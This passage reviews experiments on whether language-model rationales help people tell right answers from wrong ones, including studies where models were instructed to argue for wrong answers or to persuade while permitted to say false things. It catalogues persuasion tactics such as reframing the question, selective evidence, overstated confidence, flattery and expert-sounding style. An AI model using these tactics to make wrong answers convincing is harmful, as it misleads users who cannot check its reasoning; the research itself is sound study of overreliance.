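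The flawed experiment may be more relevant to rationales than the corrected one. In the corrected experiment, the reward model could read the passage, so it had some basis for preferring right answers, and accuracy rose. But a judge comparing rationales for choosing between the two flu-vaccination arguments has no correct answer to reward, even after reading both arguments in full.

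## Whether rationales help people tell right answers from wrong ones

A convincing rationale for a wrong answer does less damage if readers can still tell that the answer is wrong. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether readers can do this. They showed people a mix of right and wrong answers from a model, with or without rationales, and recorded which answers people accepted. The results ranged from no change in people's accuracy to a gain of 24 percentage points.

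### Acceptance, false trust and discernment

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as a behaviour and keep it apart from trust, which is a state of mind. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show how much people rely on a model. Researchers have to count which answers people accept, keeping right and wrong ones apart. As in the accuracy formula, a is the share of right answers accepted and b the share of wrong ones. Two other measures come from the same counts:

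discernment = a − b

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Suppose three people each see 100 answers, 80 of them right.

| Person | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0 points | 20.0% | 80 |
| Ben | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 40 points | 12.2% | 82 |
| Cara | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 40 points | 4.8% | 58 |

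Ben and Cara have the same discernment, but Cara is much more suspicious. She has the lowest false trust but makes the most mistakes, because she rejects half of the right answers. Ann has no discernment, yet she does nearly as well as Ben because the model is usually right.

False trust also depends on p, the share of the model's answers that are right:

false trust = (1 − p) × b ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

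With this model, Ben's false trust is 12.2%. With a model that is right only half the time, it would be 35.7%, even if he accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates. The formula for discernment doesn't include the model's accuracy, p, so discernment is better for comparing experiments whose models differ in accuracy. When half the answers are right, the share of correct judgements is 50% plus half the discernment.

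### Neutral and persuasive rationales

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran the largest of the three studies, with 320 people. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, using facts such as study time, absences and earlier failures. The other half predicted whether an American adult earned more than about $108,000 a year in today's money, using facts such as age, education and occupation.

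Each participant made 20 decisions and saw GPT-4o's prediction each time. For each task, one group of 40 people saw the prediction alone, and three other groups of 40 saw it with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. Unlike most users of a real system, participants learnt after each decision whether they were right, so they could form some idea of how reliable GPT-4o was.

The researchers varied only the last instruction in the prompt. It asked for an explanation, for a brief explanation in "a persuasive style", or for one in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". For a 28-year-old manager, the neutral rationale listed her occupation, degree and capital gains. The propaganda-style rationale described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three prompts,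 and the rationales were similar in length.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive rationales would make people less accurate. Accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.44), and the type of rationale accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. The rationales also did not noticeably change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

People followed GPT-4o significantly more often when they saw a neutral rationale than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). More persuasive wording didn't raise reliance any further. With the persuasive rationale, the increase over the prediction alone just missed significance, and with the extreme one, reliance fell back somewhat.

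The extreme condition is a poor test of what happens when a rationale becomes more convincing. Readers who recognise propaganda may discount it, and Marusich and colleagues suspect that people weren't convinced. They had checked the three versions with sentiment analysis and software that scores persuasive language, but wording that scores as persuasive may still put people off.

The unchanged accuracy is also not very surprising, because the experiment could easily have missed a gain or loss of two points. By the d(2p − 1) result, if a model is right 70% of the time, roughly GPT-4o's record here, a five-point rise in reliance on right and wrong predictions alike would raise accuracy by only two points. With 80 people in each condition making 20 decisions each, the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of at least three points, by a rough calculation.

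### What the exploratory analyses suggest

Marusich and colleagues then ran exploratory analyses, which they hadn't committed to in advance, to find out why higher reliance hadn't made people more accurate.

People accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, but the gap was clearest when they saw the prediction alone. Adding a rationale raised acceptance of wrong predictions as much as right ones, and in some cases more. If that holds up, the rationales made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

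People also took longer to decide in the extreme condition, even though timing began only once the whole rationale was on the screen. Response times varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to how long any one person took.

A smaller share of people outperformed GPT-4o after seeing a persuasive rationale (22.5%) or an extreme one (23.8%) than after seeing a neutral rationale (31.2%) or only the prediction (30.0%). The difference was not significant, but its direction is concerning because people can only outperform a model by rejecting some of its mistakes.

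The rationales came from a model that is now old. When the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their wording changed from prompt to prompt in much the same way as the older model's. The researchers therefore don't expect newer models to give substantially different results, but they haven't tested this on people.

### Reasons for an answer and against it

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose a task that people would need help with. They took problems from the entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology and recruited high-school graduates, who know some physics, chemistry and mathematics but usually not enough to solve such problems. DeepSeek R1, a model that works through a problem before answering, supplied the answers.

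Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, the text R1 produced before giving its answer, and the third saw the answer with a summary of that trace. The last two groups saw rationales written by a different model, DeepSeek V3. The one-sided rationale explained in up to 250 words why the answer was correct. The two-sided rationale gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not be, in up to 250 words each.

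Palod and colleagues report both acceptance rates, and subtracting one from the other gives the discernment:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |
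| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |

They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", but the table doesn't support this. A text that only persuaded would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. The one-sided rationale raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8. The full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. If we take these figures at face value, both texts were informative, and the full trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided rationale did.

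Two of their more specific claims also conflict with the table. They write that traces and one-sided rationales significantly increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw no rationale. In a footnote, they attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to conditions at random, so the other groups should have known just as little. They also write that only the two-sided rationale improved both acceptance rates, but the summary and the full trace did too, though the trace improved the rate for wrong answers by only 0.2 points.

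The evidence supports their warning better if the warning is limited to wrong answers. People who read a one-sided rationale accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, the highest share in the study, while people who read a two-sided rationale accepted 46.9%, the lowest. For someone who would face serious consequences from a mistake, this difference may matter more than how well people tell right answers from wrong ones overall.

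Any of these differences could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals, even where they use the word "significantly". Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If every judgement were independent, the difference in discernment between two conditions would have a standard error of about 10 points. The two-sided rationale's advantage over no rationale is 14.6 points, or about one and a half standard errors, and its advantage over the one-sided rationale is half a standard error. If the study were repeated, the five conditions could well come out in a different order.

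### What the two-sided rationale changed

If the percentages are nevertheless right, the two-sided rationale would improve people's judgements by 7.3 points however reliable the model was, because it raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7.3 points each. The benefit of the one-sided rationale grows with the model's reliability, because most of its effect is on right answers. The two rationales would be equally helpful if the model were right about 64% of the time. Above that, the one-sided rationale would produce more correct judgements, although people would also accept more of the model's errors. This assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates from a better model, which they might not if they knew it was better.

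People who saw the two-sided rationale accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw no rationale. The rationale did change which answers they accepted. The study doesn't explain how they chose, but one published example suggests a possible explanation. R1 had correctly solved a calculus problem, and V3's reasons against the answer were all hypothetical: a symmetry rule "might be misapplied", and the answer would be different if one step had the wrong sign. An attentive reader could notice that neither reason identifies an actual mistake. If V3's reasons identified actual mistakes more often when R1's answer was wrong, they would have helped even people who couldn't do the calculus. Palod and colleagues didn't test this.

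When asked whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, people said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided rationales, 72.4% of the two-sided ones and 56.5% of the full traces. V3 wrote the one-sided rationales from a prompt containing only the problem and R1's answer, so they couldn't report how R1 had reached it. People still rated these rationales highest, as one would expect if they were judging plausibility and couldn't judge faithfulness.

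### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a much better result with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty university students, 20 in each condition, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. The researchers measured how often students accepted its right answers and how often they recovered from its wrong ones by rejecting them and finding the right answer.

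| Shown with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Rationale by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Rationale by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probability for each choice | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's rationales raised students' accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, and students who read them were the only group to do better than ChatGPT-5 did alone. They accepted more of its right answers and recovered from more of its mistakes, so persuasion alone can't explain the gain. Recovery is stricter than rejection, because a student can reject a wrong answer and then pick another wrong one. Students therefore accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, so discernment was at least 36.7 points, well above anything in the exam study.

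ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write a sentence or two on each of the four answer choices, explaining what the choice claimed and how it related to the argument. A student who doubted the recommended choice could therefore read about the others. This makes the result stronger evidence for rationales that discuss all the options than for those that defend only one.

The study is small, with 20 students per condition, but the gain in accuracy is about five times its standard error by a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent. It is more worrying that the model was wrong on only four questions, because the recovery rates depend on what it happened to write about those four. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, which suggests a copying error, but their pairwise comparisons for accuracy still show a clear advantage over every other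 condition.

The same researchers found no such benefit with RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. They tested 100 students, again with 20 per condition. Students who worked alone got 24.6% right, while those who saw a model's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. Adding a rationale, a heatmap of the important parts of the image, or probabilities made no significant difference. Students who read rationales accepted 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. This was the lowest recovery rate, though the differences in recovery fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

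In a separate experiment with these puzzles, 27 students answered first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and finally after seeing either a rationale or a heatmap as an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

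### When readers can check the reasoning

The best explanation for these conflicting results is that rationales help people who can check them. On an LSAT question, a short passage contains everything needed to settle the answer. If a rationale rejects an answer choice for attacking a claim the author never makes, the student can reread the passage to see whether the author makes it. A wrong rationale therefore gives her a specific claim that she can find fault with.

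When GPT-4o predicted that a student would pass, its rationale couldn't show people whether the prediction was right. The facts it gave were already in the table on the screen, and they didn't determine the outcome, since a student with good attendance and no earlier failures can still fail. The rationale could still make the prediction sound better supported.

The exam problems do have checkable solutions, if one knows enough. Palod and colleagues asked people before each answer whether they could solve the problem, which allows a comparison between people with more and less ability to check:

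| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when people might solve it with more time | Accuracy when people could not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided rationale | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided rationale | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Full reasoning trace | 61.7% | 58.9% |

The one-sided rationale was associated with a gain of 13.6 points when people had some idea how to solve the problem and 4.5 points when they had none. This difference is consistent with the gain coming from checking, but the subgroups are small and the study has no significance tests for them either.

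The last column also shows that people who had no idea how to solve a problem still did better with a full reasoning trace. Checking can't explain this, but they may have used the quality of the trace as a clue. Overall, when people said that a trace hadn't helped them, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Traces that seemed unhelpful tended to accompany wrong answers. A confused trace can thus serve as a warning to a reader who doesn't understand the physics, much as random punctuation marks did in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. V3's one-sided rationales were tidier and gave less of a warning.

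Checking a rationale also has to be practical. A RAVEN puzzle is fully visible, so students can in principle test every sentence of the rationale against it. But they have to translate the words back into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest is demanding, and most of these puzzles were too hard for the students anyway. The rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had so much trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles that the researchers put the numbers in its prompt. Cohen and colleagues warn that the two tasks differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and other respects, so their experiments can't show which difference mattered.

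Some evidence also suggests that checkable material isn't enough. The expert rationales in the LSAT study came from Bansal and colleagues (2021). Palod and colleagues report that this earlier work found that explanations made people agree with AI recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people vetted answers that a model had drawn from documents. People with a tool that searched for relevant passages worked faster than those with the full text, and about as well. People with a model's explanation also worked fast, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long. They may have read the explanation instead of the document.

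In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review such experiments and describe the same risk. They suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, whereas sources make it easier to check. In a fact-checking experiment, Sun likewise found that people cared most about the evidence behind the AI's output, with or without an explanation. The LSAT students could see the question itself, so they could use the rationale as a guide to material they were already reading.

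All three groups studied rationales for answers a model had actually given, not texts written to deceive. Their results therefore apply to cases where a model is sometimes wrong and its rationale still supports the wrong answer.

### Longer rationales and overestimated accuracy

A reader who can't check a rationale may judge it by its length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who read the models' default explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

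According to UC Irvine's (2025) account of the study, Steyvers uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between what models know and what people think the models know. Suppose a model assigns its answers to a set of questions an average probability of 60% of being correct, and 60% of them are correct. If people who read its explanations estimate that 80% are correct, they are 20 points too confident because the explanations didn't convey the model's accurate estimate.

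The study also measures a "discrimination gap", which is closer to discernment. For this the researchers use a statistic called AUC, the chance that a person is more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always tells them apart. If people can only accept or reject an answer, and ties count as half, then

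AUC = 0.5 + discernment ÷ 2

with discernment written as a fraction. In the exam study, the 20.8 points for the two-sided rationale correspond to an AUC of about 0.60, compared with 0.53 for the answer alone. Readers were still much closer to guessing than to certainty.

Length can't explain all the results of the newer experiments. The versions that Marusich and colleagues compared were about equally long, and the two-sided rationales in the exam study had up to twice as many words as the one-sided ones but led people to accept fewer answers. The effect of length is still a reason to be cautious about prompts that make rationales longer, like Elaraby and colleagues' two-plus-two instruction.

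Steyvers and colleagues narrowed both gaps by matching the explanation to the model's confidence, so that readers saw more doubtful wording when the model was less sure. They did this by applying a selection rule to responses they had already collected, so the result shows what such a system could achieve, but they did not test one. The rule also works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the LSAT study, ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities, and students who saw those probabilities did no better than students who saw only its answer.

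## Rationales written to defend a wrong answer

When ChatGPT-5 got an LSAT question wrong, it chose the wrong answer itself and then explained it. Researchers who need hundreds of wrong answers usually choose them in advance and have a model argue for them, which changes what the experiment tests.

A model can defend its own mistake, as in the LSAT study. It can explain an answer that someone else chose and that it might never have given. Or it can follow an instruction to mislead, with permission to say false things.

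Telling a model which answer to defend is closer to ordinary use than it sounds. Elaraby and colleagues also assign the winning argument in their refinement prompt, and even a model that explains its own choice has usually stated that choice first. Palod and colleagues' one-sided rationales mixed the two cases, since one model made the mistakes and another explained them.

The choice of questions is less representative of ordinary use. A model's own mistakes cluster on questions that are hard for it, and often for the reader too, but a researcher can assign a wrong answer to a question that any current model would get right. Deliberate deception is further from ordinary use because it requires someone who wants the reader to be wrong.

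### Arguing for the second-best answer

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, gave models wrong answers to explain. They call it "adversarial helpfulness" when the resulting explanation makes a wrong answer look right. The model is helpful in that it follows its instructions, which here were to convince an audience that the assigned option was "definitely correct".

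They had the model argue for wrong answers to two kinds of problem. For 500 commonsense questions with five options each, it had to defend the option they considered second best. Another 600 problems asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model had to argue for "neither", though the right answer was always one of the other two.

Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how convincing the second-best answers were, without a rationale and then with one. They could choose 1, 3 or 5, and three workers rated each item.

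| Author of the rationale | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but the initial ratings in the first column cast doubt on them. Workers gave these ratings before reading anything by the models, and the questions appear to be the same in each row, so the three ratings should be close. Instead, they differ by more than any model's rationales raised them. GPT-4's rationales had by far the largest effect, yet the rating after workers read them was still lower than the other two initial ratings. The study also has no group that rated an answer twice without reading a rationale, so some of the increase may come from looking at the question again.

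The results for model judges are weaker still. Vicuna-33B's average rating of the second-best answers rose from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM-70B's from 3.35 to 3.70, while Mixtral-8x7B's hardly changed. But the study reports the same averages whichever of the three models wrote the rationales. Either someone copied one set of figures across the table or the judges barely responded to the text of the rationales.

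The analysis of how the rationales worked has lasted better. GPT-4 Turbo looked for ten persuasion strategies in them. These are the frequencies of the three that matter most here, with the range across the three models:

| Strategy | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing the question | 48–57% | 92–95% |
| Selective evidence | 67–79% | 43–67% |
| Overstated confidence | 38–65% | 62–78% |

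In one example of reframing, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water. The second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water, which obviously follows. GPT-4 argued for "neither" because the second sentence leaves out the clothes and the path. That is true, but it addresses whether the second sentence repeats everything in the first, not whether it follows from the first. A reader who checks each statement in this rationale will find nothing false, so she has to notice that the question has changed to catch the error.

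People gave GPT-4's rationales an average of 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, even though all of them supported a wrong answer. If the raters were right about the facts, checking facts alone would have caught few of these rationales.

The strategies are less useful as signs that an answer is wrong. The prompt for the commonsense questions told the model not to admit that any other option was possible, which amounts to asking for overconfidence. Anyone who explains a choice in three sentences has to select evidence, and Ajwani and colleagues expect to find the strategies in rationales for right answers too, but they didn't count them there.

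The researchers also tested whether models reach wrong conclusions by finding an alternative chain of reasoning. As a proxy, they asked models to find another route through a small graph to a given endpoint. Most failed, which suggests that the rationales relied more on rhetoric than on deduction. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones could probably use both. Unlike this experiment, later ones have included a comparison with wrong answers given without reasons, and have recorded what people do after several encounters with the same model.

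### Adding reasons to a wrong verdict

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a wrong verdict from the effect of the reasons given for it. People in the United States rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

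The researchers call the explanations for wrong verdicts deceptive, but they did not tell GPT-3, an early language model, to deceive. Here too, they assigned the answer, giving the model a headline and having it complete "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They then picked the most relevant and least repetitive completions, so people saw GPT-3's best explanations.

The published article covers 589 people and 11,780 ratings. The earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings because it includes a second group who judged trivia. The results for news headlines are safer to use than those for trivia, because one of the preprint's printed examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes as deceptive an explanation that the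 box is bright orange, which it is. If the experiment used the item as printed, people who believed the "deceptive" explanation were right.

The study reports these effects on belief in headlines, in points on the five-point scale:

| Headline | Wrong verdict alone | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The bare verdict caused most of the harm, and adding reasons increased that harm by a little under half. All four effects are statistically significant, but the analysis treats the ratings as independent even though each person gave 20, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

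The finding in the article's title, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones, may result from how the study measured change, which was by how far a rating moved in either direction. Someone who initially rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point when the system correctly calls it true, but down by three when the system calls it false. If people lean even slightly towards the truth at the start, wrong verdicts have more room to change their ratings. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that novelty or emotional content may explain the result. The difference in room for movement is a simpler explanation, and it would apply even if the honest explanations were better written.

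#### Logical validity

Each explanation was logically valid or invalid. If the reasons given in a valid explanation were true, its verdict would have to be right. The researchers give the example of a false headline claiming that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported the headline by describing a nationwide bus tour with a different name. This explanation is invalid because, even if the tour were real, it wouldn't show that the organisation had announced the event.

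For false headlines, belief ratings were 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones. That gap is about as large as the average boost from adding an explanation, so a reason that didn't support the verdict seems to have persuaded people little more than giving no reason. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference, so an irrelevant objection was apparently enough to make people doubt them.

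With only 28 headlines, split by truth and by validity, each of these comparisons depends on roughly seven deceptive explanations, so one unusually believable headline could shift the result. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a plain-language summary of the study, concludes that teaching people logic could help to protect them. This might help against invalid explanations like the one about the bus tour. But a valid argument from an invented fact would pass a logic check, and such explanations worked best on false headlines.

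People who scored higher on a test of resisting their first intuition did not resist the deceptive explanations significantly better. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading reasons to believe it. That may reflect overconfidence, since nobody tested their actual knowledge.

### Trust in wrong answers that sound expert

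An attacker who can't change a model's answers might still change how the model explains them. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied this threat with 205 people, who each rated 40 answers, 10 right and 30 wrong, to multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the rationales, again for assigned answers, in styles set by the prompts. The researchers dropped the rationales that a model judge rated least trustworthy.

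People rated their willingness to rely on each answer from 1 to 7. The study's main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust in wrong answers with styled rationales − average trust in right answers with ordinary rationales

A large negative gap means people trust the wrong answers much less than the correct ones, as they should. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answers more.

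| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.38 | 4.75 | −0.37 |
| Person relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Person relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

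Fan and colleagues stress that trust was nearly identical for right and wrong answers. That is true only of the second row, which covers the roughly 65% of ratings where people said they relied on the explanation. Across all ratings, people trusted wrong answers slightly less on a seven-point scale.

The other rows fit the idea that rationales mislead people who can't check them. Trust fell sharply for wrong answers to easy questions, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The positive gaps for health and business are harder to explain. The researchers point to the authoritative tone and statistics common in those fields, but the particular questions may also have had unusually tempting wrong answers.

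The gap can't measure how much trust the styling preserved, because the answer changes from right to wrong at the same time as the rationale changes from ordinary to styled. Comparisons between styles are more informative. People kept the most trust when a rationale read like an expert's work, with a neutral tone, references or figures, and a type of reasoning that suited the subject. Flattery and displays of sympathy preserved less trust in most subjects. A careful writer would use the same expert style to explain a right answer, so readers can't reject a rationale for its style alone.

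The ranking of exact style combinations is less reliable. If the researchers used all 126 possible combinations, each had only about 50 ratings for wrong answers. One combination also appears twice among the ten least trusted, with two different scores.

Trust also fell slightly over the 40 questions. Fan and colleagues report that it fell much further after consecutive detected attacks, from about 4.1 after one to nearly 2 after ten. But they counted any rating of 3 or below for a wrong answer as a detection. Someone who gives ten low ratings in a row is probably sceptical to begin with and likely to give another, so this pattern doesn't show that people learned from experience to distrust the system.

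### Advisers with a track record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested learning directly by controlling how often an adviser was right. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

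The advisers in the first three experiments were copies of GPT-4.5. The researchers told them to persuade as effectively as possible and allowed them to say false things, which amounts to an instruction to mislead whenever the assigned answer is wrong. The participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first experiment, 123 students learnt the right answer after every conversation. The last conversation was about a question on which they had little confidence, and the adviser's answer was wrong about half of the time. Students switched to that answer in 95% of cases if the adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had been right in none. In the second experiment, another 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made almost no difference to how often they switched (90%, 88% and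 89%).

Low confidence may have made persuasion too easy, so the third experiment, with 420 students, made it harder. The last conversation was about the question that each student had answered most confidently and correctly, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students had no conversation and saw only a static hint, a line stating which answer was correct without any reasons. These are the shares who gave up their right answer:

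| Form of advice | Feedback on earlier questions | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint | No | 19% | 16% |

People learnt to ignore an adviser that was always wrong when they got feedback. Without feedback, they followed both advisers about equally; the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

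Jones and colleagues conclude that people who get feedback can match their reliance to an adviser's reliability, to some extent. But everyone in the table who followed the advice was misled. After seeing an adviser be right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of on its advice. Without feedback, the same adviser misled 38%. By a rough calculation, that difference is about three standard errors. Feedback protected people from a bad adviser but made them more likely to follow a good adviser's rare error. The second effect may matter more for users of current models, which are right about most everyday questions.

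Overall, static hints changed 17% of the answers and conversations changed 42%, so being told an answer was much less persuasive than hearing a case for it. But a good record made hints and conversations more persuasive to a similar extent. People seem to have learnt that the source was usually right, even without any reasons or rapport. The experiment didn't include a written rationale that people could read but not reply to. Its effect probably lies somewhere between those of hints and conversations, but the table doesn't show exactly where.

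Several features of the design make persuasion look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. The students earned nothing for being right, and the adviser disagreed with all of them at the end, so their answers had plenty of room to shift. The adviser was also instructed to hold its position. Even so, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded, mostly when it was defending a false answer to someone who disagreed. A model defending its own mistake has no such instruction and may concede more often when a user objects. But it may also argue better for an answer it rates as plausible than for one a researcher assigned. Jones and colleagues didn't test models defending their own mistakes, so we can't tell from their figures which effect is larger.

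A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. GPT-5 won agreement in 83% of all conversations, and human advisers did in 65%. GPT-5 succeeded in 90% of the final conversations after a perfect record, compared with 55% after a mixed one. A perfect record hardly helped the human advisers (51% compared with 45%), perhaps because they often couldn't explain even the right answers well.

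In the four experiments, conversations in which the adviser opened with flattery were more likely to end in agreement, even after the researchers allowed for how the person had begun. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that flattery in a written rationale usually lowered trust. A compliment may come across differently in a reply to something the person has just said. But flattery was not randomly assigned in the conversations, so the adviser may also have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

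### When true claims have an advantage

In the first experiment, the adviser won agreement in the final conversation 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be chance. Readers therefore lacked the protection they would have had, even without feedback, if true answers were much easier to defend than false ones.

Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the model's record couldn't distort the comparison. True claims succeeded 81% of the time and false ones 71%. The advantage of true claims rose from about 1 percentage point when people had started out 50% confident to about 17 points when they had started out 90% confident.

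Most of the resistance came from people who were confident and right. For people who were initially right, the estimated chance that the model would persuade them of a false answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%. People who were wrong remained easy to persuade however confident they were. This makes sense if confident people who are right often know something that contradicts the false argument, while people who are unsure have nothing to test it against. The protection is limited because people mostly ask a model about things they aren't sure of. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

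Static hints had no truth advantage, even among confident people, so false answers didn't look less plausible than true ones when presented without an argument. People needed to hear the argument or question it before its weaknesses helped them reject a false answer. A written rationale lets them read the argument but not question it.

It's also unclear whether truth itself caused the advantage. The model would usually have given the true answer anyway, and it may argue better for answers that its training favours. If so, the advantage would disappear when a model defends its own mistake, because its training then favours the false answer. The human advisers' results are some evidence against this explanation, since they were about as successful when arguing for the true answer to questions they had originally got wrong (57%) as to questions they had got right (55%).

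People who noticed that an adviser was unreliable still couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, people whose adviser was always wrong thought it almost equally likely that the adviser had made errors (an average rating of 5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). A user who catches a model in one mistake about physics might reasonably still ask it about history, but she would stop if she knew that someone had set it up to mislead her.

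## Persuasive rationales in debate assistance

The debate assistant that Elaraby and colleagues had in mind makes its recommendation from only a topic and two arguments for the debater's side. It has no information about the audience or what the other side is likely to say. The instruction to recommend an argument regardless of one's own opinion comes from the guidelines for the annotators who labelled the arguments. A model that agrees with the labels therefore picks the arguments those annotators would have recommended, which may not be the ones that would win a particular debate.

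### The debater and her audience

The rationale has to persuade the debater to take the advice, and the argument then has to persuade her audience. One can succeed without the other. Suppose the flu-vaccination rationale convinces a debater to open with bodily autonomy, but her audience turns out to be nurses who worry far more about patients losing trust in medicine. The rationale has then persuaded her to use an argument that is a poor choice for that audience.

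Researchers could measure the effect on audiences by having debaters use the recommended argument with some audiences and the rejected one with others. This would provide a kind of ground truth about which argument persuades those audiences, but not about which is sound.

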